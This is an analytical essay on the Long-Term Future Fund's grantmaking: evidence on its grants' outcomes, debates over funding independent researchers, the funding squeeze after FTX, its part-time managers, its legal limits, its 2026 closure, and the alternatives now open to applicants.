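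The table doesn't show how much good the grants did. An ambitious project that fell short of its goal counts as a failure even if it achieved more than a modest one that succeeded. One commenter pointed out that the results are consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the total impact. Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better, and that individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations. Only one of the grants was for upskilling, so the review is almost no help in judging the grants for study and career changes that became common in 2022.

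The only evidence on what became of early-career LTFF grantees is a quick check by a commenter on the EA Forum, who later spent about 20 minutes looking up some 18 of them. At least 14 were doing clearly relevant work in AI safety, effective altruism or the reduction of catastrophic risks, and the commenter could not quickly tell what the other four were doing. That is a success rate of at least 78%, on a generous definition of success. The commenter took it as moderate evidence against the worry that the movement draws in many people and then has no place for them. Someone else objected that LTFF grantees are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, and so the least likely to be left without a place. The check also doesn't show how many of the 14 would have found such work without a grant.

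In 2023, in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, another grantmaker asked for the success rate of upskilling grants, because it would affect whether they recommended that path to people. The managers replied that their own light checks suggested the grants were often useful, and that they hoped to share data in a few months. They were trying to get outside groups to do most of the evaluation, to reduce bias. The fund does not appear to have published the results before it closed, and the managers did not mention them in the closing announcement. This is a serious gap, because upskilling was among the things the fund paid for most often.

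### The argument over independent research

Sempere's review was soon cited in a dispute over whether the LTFF was too wary of independent researchers. Adam Gleave had written that he tended to apply "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research. In June 2021, in a comment on Vollmer's announcement of rolling applications, a forum user called xccf contrasted this with Sempere's finding that individuals had done better than organisations. xccf argued that the managers' hesitation did not seem to be "justified by the data".

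Oliver Habryka disagreed that the managers were sceptics. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. But he thought independent research was a trap for certain people, who would waste their abilities and might have a pretty bad time, so he saw reason to think carefully about each grant. Vollmer agreed that such work was very hard, psychologically and intellectually, and did not want to pay people to do it alone if they would do much better in an organisation. He also believed that the grant the LTFF had rated most highly was for independent research.

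xccf thought this was paternalistic, because applicants know their own psychology, research interests and prospects at various organisations far better than a busy grantmaker does. xccf also argued that if the managers were worried about wasted years, they should have been even warier of doctorates, which last five to ten times as long. Habryka said that he was more hesitant to recommend graduate school, and that he was fairly sure the fund supported many fewer people to attend it than to do independent research. But he disagreed that the risk grew in proportion to the time, because many people leave a PhD that doesn't suit them.

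Sempere's data can't settle this, because his sample was small and contained only people the managers had chosen to fund. If the independent researchers who cleared a high bar did well, the bar may have been too high, or it may have correctly excluded people who would have done worse. To tell which, we would need to know what happened to the people just below it. The managers had no published evidence for their side either, since a search for successful projects was unlikely to find anyone harmed by independent research.

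The two sides partly agreed. xccf suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the grant, and Habryka thought the fund had already done this a few times. Researchers who stopped early would still lose their income, though, which is why Vollmer had suggested generous pay over a short period.

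## What limited the fund's flexibility, and why did it close?

The LTFF turned down many people in 2023 whom it would have funded a year earlier. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, destroying the fortune behind one of the largest funders of work on the long-term future. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated that 28% of the grants made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar, assuming the managers' numerical ratings were consistent over time.

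Then the fund's own money ran low. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $992,871 left on 3 July, enough for roughly one more month of grants. At that point, the managers put about the bottom 40% of the grants above the bar on hold. They did not tell the applicants straight away. When a forum user asked about this, a manager replied that they planned to tell the applicants that week unless donations suddenly rose.

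Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and now offered to match small donors two to one, up to $3.5 million. Donors used up the whole match. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the bar for funding peaked around September 2023, then fell back to about its level in early 2023.

Applicants' chances fell by about half between the two reporting periods:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
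|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Rejected after a brief look | about 25% | about 19% |
| Rejected after a fuller assessment | about 37% | about 62% |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |

The additional rejections came after managers had read the applications properly, as one would expect from a fund that was short of money. The rise in the funding bar at the end of 2022 can't explain the whole fall in the acceptance rate, because removing 28% of the grants would have cut it only from 37.4% to about 27%. Further rises in 2023 probably account for much of the rest, and the applications may also have become weaker on average.

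A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund gives an idea of the bar for individual applicants. It contains fictionalised versions of grants that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One is a $60,000 stipend for six months of independent research on whether language models might behave deceptively. The imagined applicant has published in major machine learning venues and has expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another is $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to do interpretability research at weekends. A newcomer with a study plan would have had trouble competing with these applications.

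The shortage also made Oliver Habryka reconsider how much the fund paid people. He thought it plausible that the LTFF should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people, so it could cope better with another funding shock. He was very unsure about this, and his $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner still followed the old rule.

### Part-time managers

The managers were short of time, which more money would not have fixed. The number of applications a year roughly quadrupled between 2020 and early 2023, but the LTFF still relied on people who had other jobs. Bergal said they usually spent 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, and possibly less by the time she wrote. The fund asked for at least five hours a week, but many managers did less. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

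In mid-2023 the LTFF had four permanent managers and five guests. If all nine had worked five hours a week, they would have had 45 hours for about 17 weekly applications, or a little over two and a half hours per application. That time had to cover reading and discussing the application, asking for references, and writing to the applicant.

Bergal thought the basic problem was the fund's structure. The managers had no formal boss, so she could not count on anyone, including herself, to work reliable hours or track deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse because each had its own deadline, whereas managers could plan around a short busy period when the fund ran rounds. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each decision mattered more, and at least one manager was overwhelmed with work on the aftermath.

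As chair, Bergal did much of the extra work. She assigned applications, chased deadlines and gave a second opinion on applications that only one manager had read, which by 2023 was most of them. She said the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Hiring had not worked well as a remedy. Good researchers mostly wanted to do research, and Bergal was not convinced that they should spend time on grants instead. When the fund took on people she thought weaker, they sometimes missed a serious flaw in an application or rejected a very good one. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself.

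Joel Becker, commenting on her post, suggested training junior grantmakers to spot possible harms and letting them approve low-risk grants without a check. He also wondered why regranting programmes, which give individuals a budget to hand out, had found part-time grantmakers so easily at FTX's foundation and the funding platform Manifund. Bergal replied that regrantors choose which grants to look at and when, whereas an LTFF manager has to deal with whatever arrives. Adam Gleave had left the LTFF and become a regrantor at Manifund.

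### Rounds or rolling applications

Bergal still defended the switch to rolling applications, the biggest change she had pushed for as chair. She thought it had greatly increased the fund's impact, because the LTFF was the only funder that would consider "anything, anytime" and so saw opportunities that funders with deadlines or narrower interests missed. She listed a return to rounds as one way to fix the delays, but did not plan to push for it in her remaining months.

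In *Uncommon career advice*, JJ Hepburn, whose non-profit had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF, argued for rounds because he thought certainty mattered more to applicants than speed. He thought someone who expects an answer in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Publishing the median wait doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited five days longer than the median still doesn't know whether to send a reminder.

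Hepburn's ideal fund would open to applicants and donors on the same day and close to both 90 days later. The managers would have a fixed budget and a fixed set of applications, so they would not need to delay a good project in the hope of more donations, or reject one in case something better arrived the following week. They would rank the applications and answer by a date chosen to be very easy to meet. Afterwards they would publish the total requested and the total granted, so people could see how many had missed out for lack of money.

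Someone from the fund's side replied that a good share of its most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Applications also take very different amounts of time to assess. A round keeps people with easy cases waiting needlessly, and managers may have to reject a promising but difficult case because of the deadline. Hepburn accepted that some people need money fast, but thought a separate service should handle them. In his view, the LTFF was trying to serve every kind of applicant through one form and was crowding out new funders that might have served some of them better.

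The two systems are easier to combine than this argument suggests. The LTFF was using both when Vollmer wrote his post. Ordinary applicants had a date to plan around, and the managers could still act quickly for the few who needed it. The fund then went without rounds for three and a half years, and many applicants faced the long waits during that time.

### Who the managers knew

In March 2021 a commenter named Peter asked under Vollmer's post whether it was a problem that effective altruism had so few large donors. He wrote that if a particular person didn't like you, you might be "straight up dead for funding".

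Vollmer thought the benefits of having only a few large funders mostly outweighed the drawbacks. Money was plentiful at the time and good projects were scarce, so he wanted funders to pool resources and start projects themselves. He also worried that with many independent funders, a harmful project could get funded if just one of them missed the danger. If EA Funds thought a grant was good but might do harm, it would lean against making it unless other grantmakers had looked into the risk and agreed with its judgement. Still, he guessed that three to five large donors would be better than the one to three that existed.

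Another commenter pointed out that five donors would be no safer than one if they all consulted the same expert. Asya Bergal replied that the funds deliberately chose managers with different views who trusted different experts. Managers consulted anywhere from no experts, when the answer was clear, to five or more. Under the voting system, an application generally got funded if any one manager was really excited about it.

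Zhang and colleagues described how the managers applied this rule to a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated the grant was strongly in favour, but two others who looked closely were not convinced that it met the bar. The managers put it to a vote and it passed. They reasoned that a project one person loves is more likely to be a great success than one everybody mildly likes.

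But the rule only protects applicants whose applications several managers read. By 2023 most applications had only one assessor, and Bergal checked the result. If the assessor was unimpressed, another manager who might have loved the project would probably never see it. This made Peter's worry more reasonable in 2023 than when he raised it, even though the rule hadn't changed.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, gave a similar account in a comment on Bergal's reflections. She said that known applicants were much more likely to get money, and that the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community. She also thought the lack of time favoured individuals over ambitious new organisations, because a large budget or an unfamiliar plan takes longer to assess. In those cases the managers relied more on Open Philanthropy's opinion. This made the two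 funders less independent than an applicant might assume, and Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF.

Kagan had left because of her work on another board after FTX collapsed. She did not come back, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had tried something similar and found that it made more work for her, but her hires were still part-time and had little training. The LTFF never really tested Kagan's proposal of full-time managers with proper support, although Linchuan Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time by early 2024. From August 2023, the LTFF distanced itself from Open Philanthropy.

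### What the law ruled out

Charity law limited which grants the managers could approve. Vollmer's February 2021 call for applications named two kinds that the funds would probably be unable to make. The first was a grant for a list of possible projects. Applicants could propose several, but the fund had to confirm a specific one before paying. The second was a grant for self-development "not directly related to the common good", because a grant had to benefit the public more than any individual.

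Evan Hubinger's offer in September 2021 seems to conflict with both rules, since he invited requests for financial reserves during a career change and for the freedom to switch projects. The freedom to switch may be easier to reconcile with the rules. The fund had to agree on a project before it paid, but that didn't necessarily stop a grantee from asking to change it later, and Jay Bailey changed his plan halfway through his upskilling grant. Financial reserves are harder to justify because the individual benefits immediately, while the public benefits only if that person goes on to do useful work.

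The fund's upskilling grants paid people to research subjects like AI alignment so that they would learn more about them or might move into the field. In 2023 the fund's lawyers asked the managers to add a note on these grants to their report. The note presents the grants as part of the fund's charitable purpose of encouraging "qualified and thoughtful individuals" to find solutions to global catastrophic risks. On this reading, an applicant who wanted money to study had to show how the study would help with one of those risks. The eligibility criteria, also added at the lawyers' request, called for evidence of the necessary skills and a strong interest in a relevant area.

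Parts of the criteria were too broad to be much use to applicants. According to them, the fund was interested in people who were starting out, were considering a career change or had "several years of experience". When a commenter remarked that this sounded like everyone, a manager explained that the fund was excited to support people with up to 3 to 10 years of experience, or more. The commenter replied that this still covered everyone. The manager admitted that some of the wording was a compromise with other people at Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds.

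### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August 2026, nearly four times what it held in July 2023. In the announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh wrote that the managers had decided to step back and that they thought donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. He gave his own reasons and warned that his colleagues might not share all of them.

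He first described how much the field had changed. Few funders made AI safety grants when the LTFF started in 2017, but by 2026 others were making large numbers of them, including for career transitions. Bergal had hoped for this in 2023. The change suggests that Hepburn was too pessimistic about the LTFF crowding out new funders, since many appeared while it was still running.

Parikh also disagreed that the fund needed full-time grantmakers. He thought its reliance on part-time grantmakers, which Bergal blamed for the delays, was a large part of what made it worth running. He thought that people who only assess grants lose touch with the work itself and find it hard to back good ideas that are unfashionable. The LTFF had been built on the judgement of people who spent most of their time doing such work. But small grants take a lot of processing, which suits a dedicated full-time team, and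 he and the other managers now had other things to do that they thought mattered more.

Parikh's last reason was legal. He wrote that most of the LTFF's grants were well within what the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could do, but many of those he was most excited about were awkward for it, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. These took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk, and some also put the reputation of CEA and effective altruism at risk. Over time, he found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle.

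Parikh called CEA's caution a reasonable trade for it to make, but "it just isn't the trade I want to make". A charity with many other programmes has more to lose from one bad grant than a fund manager does. This caution was a problem for independent researchers because grants to individuals, the LTFF's speciality, were among the kinds that caused trouble. Nobody outside the fund, including applicants, could tell whether a manager had turned down an idea on its merits or because of the paperwork.

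About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), EA Funds' replacement for the LTFF. The managers kept control of the rest and planned to spend it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka's platform waived its usual 5% in fees to avoid an apparent conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but thought the larger conflict was over who would get the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. Kagan had made a similar complaint, which the fee waiver does not address.

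According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the managers intend to allocate the final balance in late 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had recommended the LTFF but did not extend the recommendation to TAIF, because the new fund has a different team and scope. It plans to evaluate TAIF in early 2027.

### Where independent researchers can apply now

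The LTFF's old page now has only a notice, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, which directs visitors to TAIF. Individuals can apply to TAIF at any time. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, and Parikh advises it. TAIF covers biosecurity and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

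TAIF will probably consider upskilling grants, but they don't seem to be a priority, and a researcher starting a new project is a better fit. Its page lists training for researchers among the things it supports, but EA Funds argued in the launch announcement that the field already had plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, and far fewer ways to start new organisations. Someone who wants to study for three months may also need less than $10,000, as several of the LTFF's grantees did in 2022.

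EA Funds gave no response time for TAIF and warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. It promised to publish figures in a quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by those reports. The first report does not appear to have come out by early December, so applicants still have no public evidence of how long TAIF takes to respond or how many people it accepts.

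Lightcone Commons brings many funders together. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. If one is giving $4 million and another $2 million, and both want to pay a researcher's $60,000 stipend, they pay $40,000 and $20,000. An applicant may therefore need to convince only one evaluator, if funders with enough money follow that evaluator, much as one excited manager was usually enough at the LTFF.

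The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting. Individuals are eligible, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Staff work out whether an individual's project counts as charitable and, if it does, arrange for a non-profit to receive the grant on their behalf. Some funders on the platform can also pay for work that isn't charitable, so the kind of open-ended study the LTFF had to refer to private donors in 2021 can compete for funding there directly. Applicants in Russia and India are unlikely to get anything because sending money there is nearly impossible.

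Funders, evaluators and people with a budget for quick grants can see an application by default, and they may share it with outsiders or reveal that someone applied. The platform asks applicants with highly sensitive information to leave it out and have evaluators contact them directly.

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* showed that the first round had been decided by mid-November 2026. Habryka planned a round about every three months, with applications due two months before decisions, and expected to announce the second set of decisions around 22 January 2027. If he keeps to that schedule, someone who applies in December has probably missed the January round and will hear in late April, unless someone with a quick-grant budget funds them first.
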